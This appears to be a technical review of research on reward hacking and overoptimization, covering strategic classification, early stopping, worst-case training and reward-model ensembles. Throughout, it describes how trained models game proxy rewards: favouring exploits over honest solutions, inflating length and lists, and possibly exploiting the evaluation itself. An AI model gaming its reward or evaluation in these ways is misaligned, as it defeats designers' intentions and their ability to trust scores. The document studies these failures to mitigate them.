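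In the worked lending example, the most accurate threshold is still 0.75. If applicants who move up to the threshold really become that likely to repay, accuracy is 71.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and 78.1% at 0.75. But the stricter threshold doesn't produce more improvement, because applicants make the same total effort at both. The overall repayment probability rises by 3.1 percentage points either way.

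Shrivastava and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on US income data, using a fitted model to label people after they had responded. The table shows how much improvement can be lost by defending against gaming.

| Classifier | People who changed their features | People who became qualified | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Treats responses as gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
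| Allows for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

The classifier designed against gaming was more accurate than the one that ignored responses, but the third classifier produced more than three times as much improvement as it did. Shrivastava and colleagues proved that, if the designer can't learn how features affect outcomes, the best gaming-proof classifier is at least as accurate as the best one that ignores responses. That guarantee doesn't always hold for trained classifiers. On law school data, where the training gave extra weight to the rarer label, the gaming-proof classifier had an error of 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for the one that ignored responses.

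The model's central assumption fails when answers leak. It assumes that students with the same mark are equally likely to know the material, but a student who scores 80 by memorizing leaked answers is less likely to know it than one who earned the mark. The model in effect assumes that the features cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues call the deterministic version of this assumption the strongest possible causal model.

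### Tests in a series

A student who cares only about her result on a single exam will always cheat if it is easier to gain a point by cheating than by studying. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies a series of tests with rising standards and rewards. After each test, the student moves up, moves down, or stays where she is if the result is unclear. Cheating helps her only on the current test, while studying also helps her on the next one, though she forgets some of what she learned.

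In the simulations, gaining a point takes 0.80 units of effort by studying and 0.75 by cheating, and students retain 90% of what they know from one test to the next. Keeping a score of 3 by cheating takes 2.25 units on every test. An honest student needs 2.40 units to reach 3 from zero, then 0.24 per test to relearn what she forgets.

The steps between levels must be small, because the students in the main analysis look only one test ahead. If the next level is too far above an honest student, she decides the work isn't worth it and gives up. Huang and colleagues proved that sufficiently small steps give a student who never cheats a higher long-run payoff than one who never studies. This no longer holds if cheating takes far less effort than studying, or if the rewards are very large. In the simulations, adding levels while keeping the top standard fixed increased the honest student's advantage.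 Forgetting also limits the level she can reach, however the levels are set.

Occasional studying can make the tests less accurate. When a simulated student studied less than about a tenth of the time, her occasional gains in knowledge let her reach more levels where she could cheat.

The proof compares only students who never cheat with students who never study. Huang and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning algorithm that could do both and had a long planning horizon. It could end up studying more than it cheated, especially when the steps were small. The reward gave it an incentive to study by subtracting a penalty for the effort each action took. Training a language model against a reward model usually involves no such penalty.

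### Does a trained model choose its effort?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a related model to AI systems. An answer has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the reward covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns. The designer gives quality i a weight w_i, and the reward gives each covered quality a weight r_i. The system behaves as if its own weights were

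- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a covered quality
- (1 − λ)w_i for an uncovered quality

where λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the reward drives its behaviour, as opposed to the designer's goals that it has already absorbed.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is covered, with w = 1 for both, r = 1 and λ = 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality. An even split would be ideal, so the true reward is about 5% lower than it could be. Wang and Huang proved that uncovered qualities never get more effort than they should, and that the true reward always falls short of the ideal. They also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact. The number of qualities to check therefore grows with the square of the number of tools, and they think spending on evaluation is unlikely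 to keep up. They present no experiments.

One of their corollaries wrongly states that a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its weight in the reward is below its true weight. The effort it gets depends on its weight relative to those of the other qualities. If r falls to 0.9 in the example, the system's weights are 0.95 and 0.5, and the covered quality still gets 78% of the effort.

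The model also can't show what is lost by making a reward conservative. As the reward weights shrink towards zero, the system's choices approach the ideal, because its remaining weights are proportional to the designer's, so an untrained system would need no reward at all. The model leaves out pure cheating too, because every quality has some value to the designer. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model includes it, because an activity can raise a mark without being one the evaluator wants.

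Wang and Huang claim only that an AI system behaves as if it weighed up its effort, not that it literally does. They suggest testing whether its choices stay consistent as budgets and prices change. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) likewise compares AI systems with workers who cut corners when nobody can observe their effort. One reason it gives is that people struggle to communicate their goals fully to an AI system, which is a different problem from a worker's dislike of effort.

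Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, offer some evidence on how language models allocate effort. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to advise simulated people facing decisions such as loan approval and hiring. The advice produced average gains similar to those of the standard best-response model but spread effort more evenly across features. The models were advising others, though, and nobody had trained them on the decision rule.

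In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an answer's rarity under the starting model plays the role that effort plays for people. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer commits to a reward and the language model responds optimally under the penalty. After training, the odds between two answers equal their starting odds times e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards and β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose a starting model produces an exploit 9% of the time, an honest solution 1% of the time and a failed attempt otherwise. Moving all the probability to the exploit would incur a penalty of β·log(1/0.09), or 2.4β, compared with 4.6β for the honest solution. A long, careful solution incurs no extra penalty unless it is also rare or the designer penalizes length.

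If the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward, the exploit stays nine times as common, however large the reward. Gradient updates can raise that ratio before the penalty takes effect. In the simplest method, an answer's log-probability score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The exploit is more common, so its score rises faster even when the rewards are equal.

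Even a designer who knows the true reward can set a pass mark too high. Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that, if rewards must lie between zero and some cap, the best reward gives the full amount to answers above a certain true quality and nothing to those below it. The best cutoff equals the average true quality of the model's answers after training with that cutoff. A higher cutoff would withhold reward from answers that are better than this average.

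Making a test stricter therefore doesn't by itself favour honest solutions. If the stricter test still passes both the exploit and the honest solution, the odds remain nine to one in favour of the exploit. If it fails both, the reward encourages neither. An additional check that gives the honest solution 3β more reward multiplies its relative odds by about 20, so honest solutions make up 69% of the two combined. Tests that separate style from substance in reward models are meant to provide this kind of check.

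## Stopping training early in small simulated environments

A designer with no extra check to separate exploits from improvements can stop training before the exploits outweigh the improvements, but may stop too soon. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, could measure the loss from stopping too soon because they used small simulated environments and chose the true reward themselves. Their stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but that loss averaged between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

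### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Each environment has a finite set of states, some actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state s and action a. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps:

η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The values η(s, a) are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a)·R(s, a) over all pairs, so a reward function R acts as a direction, and policies further along it earn more. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

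Suppose a cleaning robot always spends half its time in the kitchen and half in the hall. Let x be the share of its kitchen time that it spends cleaning, and y the same for the hall. Each policy is then a point (x, y) in a square. The proxy reward is 2x + y, and training starts from random behaviour, at x = y = 0.5. If training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, x rises twice as fast as y until the policy reaches (1, 0.75). There x can't rise any further, so training has reached the boundary of the square and can raise the proxy only by raising y.

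| Reward | Start (0.5, 0.5) | Boundary (1, 0.75) | End (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: 2x + y | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| True reward if cleaning the hall does harm: 3x − y | 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| True reward if the hall matters most: x + 3y | 2 | 3.25 | 4 |

Both possible true rewards rise until training meets the boundary. Then one falls and the other keeps rising, while the proxy rises throughout.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by the angle θ between their directions, after removing any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. The angle is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the example, each true reward is 45° from the proxy. When θ is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Each boundary turns the path further from that direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall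 as training continues. A fall is also more likely when θ is larger.

### The stopping rule

The designer sees only the proxy, so she can't tell which true reward applies. Suppose she knows that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the next step of training would lower at least one of these candidate rewards exactly when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

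The rule is to stop before the first such step. The size of the proxy reward is the length of its arrow, √5 or about 2.24 in the example. With θ = 45°, the right-hand side is 1.58. On the way to the boundary, the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, which is more than 1.58, so training continues. Along the boundary it gains only 1, so training stops at (1, 0.75).

Stopping there avoids a loss of 0.25 if the true reward is 3x − y, but gives up a gain of 0.75 if it is x + 3y. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, remarking that just past the stopping point, exactly one candidate reward would almost surely fall while most others would rise. The count of exactly one is right for a path that turns gradually. At a sharp corner like this one, every candidate that penalizes hall cleaning would fall, and these make up about a fifth of the directions within 45° of the proxy. The rule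 stops training to prevent those losses, although the other four fifths would rise.

The paper describes the stopping point as worst-case optimal, meaning that of all the policies training passes through, it earns the most under the least favourable candidate, with all candidates scaled to the same size. This holds in the two-room example but not always. The rule guarantees that no candidate has fallen, but the next one to fall may not be the least favourable, and then further training can still raise the reward under the least favourable candidate. Suppose the robot divides its time equally among three rooms, the proxy is 3x + 2y + z, and θ is 16°. The rule stops at x = y = 1 and z = 0.75, where the least favourable candidate has gained 2.49 since the start. Continuing to z = 1 would raise that gain to 2.55.

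Karwowski and colleagues also give a formula that finds the best worst case among all policies. It splits a policy's point into a part along the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it, and maximizes

(part along the proxy) − tan θ × (part at right angles)

This has the same form as the conservative reward r − λu. Sideways movement replaces the uncertainty u, and the angle determines the penalty strength λ.

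### What early stopping cost

The 2023 experiments used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, environments with random transitions among up to 512 states, and branching trees. Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed policies at 27 levels of optimization, using the known transition probabilities instead of learning by trial and error. This produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so we can't use it to estimate how often a reward designed by a person would fail.

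The stopping rule eliminated the falls in true reward, but that alone is a weak test, since true reward also can't fall in a run that stops at the very start. The table shows the true reward lost when Karwowski and colleagues controlled the level of optimization with a bonus for random behaviour. With their other method, the average losses differed by about 2 percentage points at most.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost more than |
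|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Other grids | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

The losses from stopping early appear to be measured against the true reward at the end of training. Some are negative, as low as −62%, which means that stopping early gained true reward. Losses measured against the highest true reward in the run could never be negative, and they would be larger in runs where the true reward fell.

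The averages cover all 30,080 runs that didn't fail numerically, and the overall average loss is 26%. They include runs in which the true reward would never have fallen, so stopping early could only reduce it. But stopping often lost a lot of reward in runs with a fall too. For these runs, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the loss from stopping to the size of the fall it prevented. The line starts at a loss of 39% for the smallest falls and reaches zero only for falls of about 21% of the full range of true reward, though individual runs varied widely around it. In separate tests on random environments, the average fall was only about 1 to 3% of the range, counting runs without a fall as zero.

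The rule had a further advantage in these tests because Karwowski and colleagues knew both the true reward and the proxy, so they could give it the actual angle between them. They recommend early stopping mainly where it is essential to avoid a fall in the true reward.

### When the bound on the angle is wrong

A real designer has to estimate θ. In the three-room example, a bound on θ above 37° stops training once the robot always cleans the first room. A bound between 16° and 36° stops it once the robot always cleans the second room too, and a bound below 15° never stops it. If the proxy is exactly right, a bound of 40° loses 22% of the possible gain and a bound of 16° loses 8%. A bound smaller than the actual angle is more dangerous, because the true reward may then fall as far as it would without the stopping rule.

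Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle between the proxy and the true reward from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expert judgments of the true reward. They also propose using the stopping rule to decide when to ask for more information. Training stops when continuing might reduce performance on some candidate for the true reward. The designer then gets a better estimate of the reward, with a smaller bound on the angle, and training resumes. The researchers proved that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if the estimates become arbitrarily accurate, but they didn't test it on a large problem.

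*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used the possible loss from an uncertain reward to help choose which questions to ask about that reward. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

### Newer versions of worst-case training

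Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the least favourable reward throughout, instead of stopping early. They assume that the true reward has a correlation r with the proxy on the behaviour of a starting policy. The lowest possible gain over that policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

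P is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved. The formula has the same geometry as the earlier one, with r as the cosine of the angle, P as the movement along the proxy and the last square root as the sideways movement. Unlike in the earlier formula, the correlation depends only on what the starting policy does. Rewards for actions it never takes could be arbitrarily bad, so the method strongly discourages those actions.

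Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, which subtracts a simpler penalty for departing from the starting policy's behaviour. In the table, a true reward of 0 means performance equal to the starting policy's.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
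| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (true reward in thousands) | 6.0 | 6.3 | −27.54 | −1.71 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in every environment. In the pandemic simulation it also prevented real gaming, since ORPO ended up with less true reward than the starting policy. But in traffic, tomato watering and the language model, worst-case training got between 25% and 35% less true reward than ORPO. Tuning may explain some of that gap, because ORPO's settings were chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

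Knowing more about the true reward reduced the loss. In a second version, Liu and colleagues considered only rewards that were weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. This excluded many implausible rewards that the first version had to guard against. True reward rose from 12.70 to 16.46 in traffic and from 1.25 to 3.65 in the pandemic simulation, even though each true reward included a feature missing from the proxy.

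The assumed correlation matters in the same way as θ. In the tomato grid, a policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 had a worst case of −8.92 when the actual correlation was 0.4, compared with −1.37 for a policy trained for 0.4. Assuming too low a correlation did less damage. When the actual correlation was 0.9, a policy trained for 0.1 had a worst case of −0.27, compared with −0.05 for the policy trained for 0.4. But these scores don't count true reward that a policy failed to earn, so they understate the downside of caution.

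Minimax regret, an alternative to worst-case training, counts the improvement a cautious policy forgoes. Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and the most any policy could have earned under the same true reward. Suppose a cautious policy earns 1 under either of two candidate rewards, while a bolder one earns 0.9 under the first and 5 under the second. Worst-case training selects the cautious policy because 1 is more than 0.9. Minimax regret selects the bolder one because its largest regret is 0.1, compared with 4 for the cautious policy. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the two criteria agree only in special cases. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to environments whose rewards and transitions are both uncertain.

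### How much carries over to language models

The stopping rule would be hard to use on a language model. A state would be the prompt plus all the text written so far, so nobody could list the states, let alone calculate how often a policy visits each one. Even a 14-by-14 grid with five actions has more than 10^130 deterministic policies, and Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path of steepest ascent.

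The 2023 environments also left out a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, because their proxies were random mixtures of two known rewards. In the comments on a blog post about the work, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that a proxy approximately right everywhere does little harm. He argued that the serious failures happen when a proxy works in familiar situations but breaks down in new ones, as when a bounty on dead snakes leads people to farm snakes.

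One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour can be far apart by this measure. A correct bound on the angle would allow for the snake farms, but estimating it requires knowledge of situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches. Another commenter worried that in a game like *Super Mario*, the rule would stop training before the first obstacle, in case the true reward was for falling into a pit. A small enough angle rules out such opposed rewards, as someone replied, but the designer still has to justify choosing it.

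*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes another possible reason for a fall, besides boundaries, based on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. As these errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, further optimization goes from helpful to useless and then to harmful.

A designer who can measure quality during training may not need the angle. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated language-model training runs. In 60% of them the model eventually gamed its reward, and in the other 40% it kept improving. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 64.5% of the improving runs. Stopping only after two consecutive drops in a separate evaluation score wrongly ended 1.5% of them and caught 99.3% of the gaming runs. The system saved the best version of each model, so it could wait for quality to fall and then restore that version. But the simulation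 assumed that the evaluation score tracked true quality apart from random noise. If a model also learned to exploit the evaluation, the score might never drop.

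## Scoring language-model answers with several reward models

Designers training a chatbot seldom know how far the proxy reward is from the true one. To find doubtful scores, they can train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower the scores of answers on which the models disagree. In the best-known experiments, this reduced overoptimization with little or no loss of average quality. But disagreement is an unreliable sign of gaming, because reward models often make the same mistake and also disagree about correct answers.

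### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose that k reward models give an answer the scores r_1 to r_k. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning these scores into one reward:

- mean: μ = (r_1 + … + r_k)/k
- minimum, or worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- variance penalty: μ − λσ², where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from μ

The mean of the reward models' scores is not conservative, because one model with a large enough error can still raise it. The minimum score needs no tuning and is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The variance penalty is the conservative reward r − λu, where u is the variance of the scores.

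The table applies each rule to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6, 0.8, 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.52 |
| B | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 2.00 |
| C | 5.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.51 | −0.25 |

Ensembles are good at catching answers like C, which only one model rates highly. C ties with B under the mean but comes last under both conservative rules. Both conservative rules rank B first, which is right if B is a good answer. But if all three models share an error, B may be an exploit, and the scores would not reveal it. A may be a poor answer that two models overrate or a good answer that one model underrates, and the conservative rules score it the same in both cases.

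The conservative rules also need scores on a common scale. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If the second model's scores were all 2 higher, A's minimum would rise to 2.0 while B's stayed at 1.9, so the minimum rule would switch from B to A. The variance penalty would switch too, but the mean would rank the answers as before. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

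### Early evidence that caution need not reduce quality

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main tests. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

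In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model without label noise, and about 75% higher with label noise. These figures include ensembles that simply average the scores, so we can't attribute the gains to conservatism. The benefit specific to conservatism appeared with noisy labels, where averaging still led to overoptimization but the two conservative rules did not.

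In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed when the penalty was used without them, stopped it without a notable loss of gold reward. This was the strongest early evidence that a conservative reward need not reduce quality. The results depended little on the value of λ, and using five reward models instead of four usually helped little.

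Coste and colleagues tracked how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimized the mean score, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1). The penalty kept the policy close to answers the models agreed on. This would prevent the policy from exploiting one model's errors, but it would also discourage good answers that the models scored differently.

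The average gold reward can't separate these two effects. The best-of-N experiment produced the data to separate them, because the gold model scored all 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. But the researchers reported net results instead of counting the prompts on which the minimum rule selected an answer with a lower gold score than the one the mean selected.

The 30% and 75% gains were measured at the largest N. A designer with a single reward model might have closed part of the gap by stopping at a smaller N. In the main reinforcement learning comparison, the researchers chose each method's KL weight based on the final gold reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

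### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human judgments and were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about answers that optimization had selected. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from a batch of 16 more than half the time.

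Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, and Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from such models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, on summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N sampling with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%.

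Conservative scoring added little to these gains. Taking the mean of the reward models' scores was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall. On summaries, conservative rules did slightly better only when the reward models were smaller.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point, and the researchers identified several kinds of gaming that even the diverse ensembles didn't prevent:

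- In a dialogue task, about 8% of the preferred answers in the human data contained lists, as did about 8% of the rejected ones. After training, about half of the policy's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so combining their scores did not flag them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, every model may extend a slight preference for longer summaries to lengths it has never seen. Their scores for this exploit then vary little, and there may be no range of λ that separates it from an improvement.

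Conservative scoring can then let through exploits that fool all the models while lowering the reward for good answers on which the models disagree. Suppose that A in the earlier table is a good answer that one model underrates, and the alternative is an exploit scoring 1.7, 1.8 and 1.6. The mean correctly selects A, by 1.8 to 1.7, but the minimum selects the exploit, by 1.6 to 0.8. The variance penalty also selects the exploit for any λ above about 0.18.

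The median, which Eisenstein and colleagues also tested, would do better on these examples. It gives A a score of 2.0, the exploit 1.7 and C 0.6, because a single very low or very high score doesn't decide the result. But it fails if most of the models share an error.

Reward models can disagree about good answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to a correct, ordinary answer about who created Superman. Some of the spread may arise because each model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. One example is not enough to tell how often such disagreement would make a good answer rank below a worse one.

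### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty can all come from one formula. Instead of a single score, the reward for an answer is a probability distribution p, and the adversary in their model pays β times the KL divergence to replace p with a less favourable distribution. The lowest value the adversary can reach, counting this payment, is

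−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where the average is over p. If β is very large, any change is too expensive and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula gives the variance penalty mentioned earlier, μ − σ²/(2β).

For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation and can lower scores too much. With β = 1, the full formula gives answer C a score of 0.89, while the variance penalty gives it −0.25. That is below the lowest score any of the three models assigned, so no weighted average of their scores could produce it. The approximation gets worse as β falls. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives answer A a score of 0.91, while the variance penalty gives it −1.0.

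Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty for simplicity, but note that the two needn't match. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, for which this choice would imply λ = 50. That is 500 times the λ of 0.1 they used when tracking disagreement.

The variance of an answer's scores is also hard to estimate from a few reward models. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error with k models is √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% with five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. An error of 71% can easily make the less uncertain of two answers appear more uncertain, so a penalty meant for an exploit may instead lower the score of a genuine improvement.

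Uncertainty can also raise a score. Hahami and colleagues derived a second formula by averaging over the possible rewards with no adversary. When the rewards are normally distributed, it gives μ + σ²/(2β), so disagreement increases an answer's reward. This would help a good answer that the models disagree about, but also an exploit that only some of them overrate. Subtracting for uncertainty is therefore a choice, made to guard against overestimates. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many good answers either formula would lose.

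### Penalizing the policy as a whole

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that penalizing each answer separately is too pessimistic. Their method, AdvPO, uses one reward model. The model's last layer multiplies a list of features e, which describe the answer, by a list of weights. The researchers estimate how far the true weights could be from the learned ones. The uncertainty of a single answer is then

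b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where M summarizes the features in the training data and b sets the size of the margin. The value is large when an answer's features are unlike those in the data.

Subtracting this amount from every answer's score assumes the worst weights for each answer separately, even if no single set of weights could be worst for all of them. AdvPO instead uses the single set of weights that is worst for the policy's answers taken together. It replaces e in the formula with g, the average features of the policy's answers minus the average features of some reference answers, such as good answers written by people.

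Suppose that half the policy's answers are formal, with features (1, 1), and half are informal, with features (1, −1). For simplicity, let b = 1 and let M have no effect. Penalizing each answer separately gives each a penalty of √2 (about 1.41). But if the reward model overrates formality, it must underrate informality, so these errors cancel. The average features are (1, 0), which gives a joint penalty of 1. If the reference answers also average (1, 0), the joint penalty is zero.

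A change that affects every answer in the same direction doesn't cancel out. If training turns all the answers into lists and the reference answers contain few lists, AdvPO penalizes the change in full. This could help it catch the kind of gaming that Eisenstein and colleagues found, as long as the features and the margin cover the error. But AdvPO would penalize a consistent improvement in quality in the same way.

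Zhang and colleagues proved that AdvPO uses uncertainty less conservatively than separate penalties do. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences and compared the results using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgments. On Reddit summaries, separate penalties beat ordinary reinforcement learning, winning 50% of comparisons and losing 30%. AdvPO in turn beat separate penalties, winning 67% and losing 30%. In dialogue, it won 36% and lost 24.5%.

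These results don't isolate the benefit of a joint penalty, because AdvPO also used reference answers. On summaries, it won 74% of comparisons against a version of itself without reference answers and lost 17%. The paper doesn't compare that version directly with separate penalties. The win rates also don't show how many good answers either method marked down.

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and make it more expensive to change the probability of uncertain answers. They multiply each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance σ² of its reward. According to the paper, the best policy then multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/(βσ²)). This is correct only if every answer has the same variance. In general, the factor is

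e^((r − m)/(βσ²) − 1)

where m is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As an answer's variance grows, the factor approaches 1/e. A very uncertain answer therefore ends up with about 37% of its starting probability, however high its score, so this method can also suppress good answers.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one for each of seven combinations of policy and reward model. The average true reward was statistically the same in every case, but the new penalty reduced the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, that risk fell from 29% to 5%.

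The other six tests made the problem easier than it is in practice, because the reward had no systematic flaw for the policy to exploit. A language model gave each answer a range of scores. The researchers used the middle of the range as the true reward and a random draw from the range as the training reward, so the errors were random noise. All seven tests measured overall reward, so the unchanged averages may hide a loss of good answers.

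### Leaving familiar answers alone

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that most conservative methods also change the scores of familiar answers, which the reward model can judge fairly well. Their method instead separates "supported" tokens (words or parts of words) from "unsupported" ones. They train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data, and a token is unsupported if the model gives it zero probability at that point in an answer. In practice, this requires a small cutoff, since a language model's probabilities are almost never exactly zero.

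During reinforcement learning, an unsupported token receives the lowest possible value, regardless of how the reward model scores the finished answer. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values as long as the policy uses only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, training reaches the best policy that meets this restriction.

One test of the boundary compared answers produced during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the new answer was fully supported, but on only 58.10% when it was not. The boundary therefore identifies answers that the reward model judges less accurately. Because 58.10% is still better than chance, the method also discards some useful information about these answers.

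Across three sizes of reward model, the method achieved a higher gold reward than a KL penalty, ensembles of four reward models that used either the minimum score or a variance penalty, and two other baselines. The policy could also move further from its starting point before quality fell. This suggests that a KL penalty prevents improvements even among familiar kinds of answers.

The guarantee doesn't cover improvements that use unsupported tokens. A single unusual but correct word can give an answer the lowest value. The theorem compares the policy only with others that use supported tokens, so missing a better answer that uses an unsupported one doesn't count as a loss. The main experiments report average gold reward and win rates, but don't measure how many good, unfamiliar answers the method excluded.

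### Counting misranked answers

Gaming is often easier to count than lost quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports a test in a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent could collect a misleading reward by visiting traps. In the last 100 episodes, discounting uncertain rewards reduced trap visits from about 4,290 to 274 and average reward from 166 to 1.2. Most of the original reward must have come from traps, so we can't tell from the fall how much genuine reward the agent lost. The result is harder to interpret because another table in the paper lists only 10 trap visits for the new method on a grid of the same size.

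Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the loss for language models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. When a scoring rule gets a pair wrong, it scores the better answer below the worse one. They also used each rule to train a policy with 3 billion parameters, and a language model compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows both sets of results.

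| Scoring rule | Pairs ranked correctly | Safety pairs ranked correctly | Training steps to best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 82.9% | 75.3% | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 84.8% | 78.6% | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 82.4% | 73.9% | 896 | 50.3% |
| Variance penalty, five models | 84.0% | 76.0% | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' model | 84.2% | 76.8% | 960 | 54.7% |

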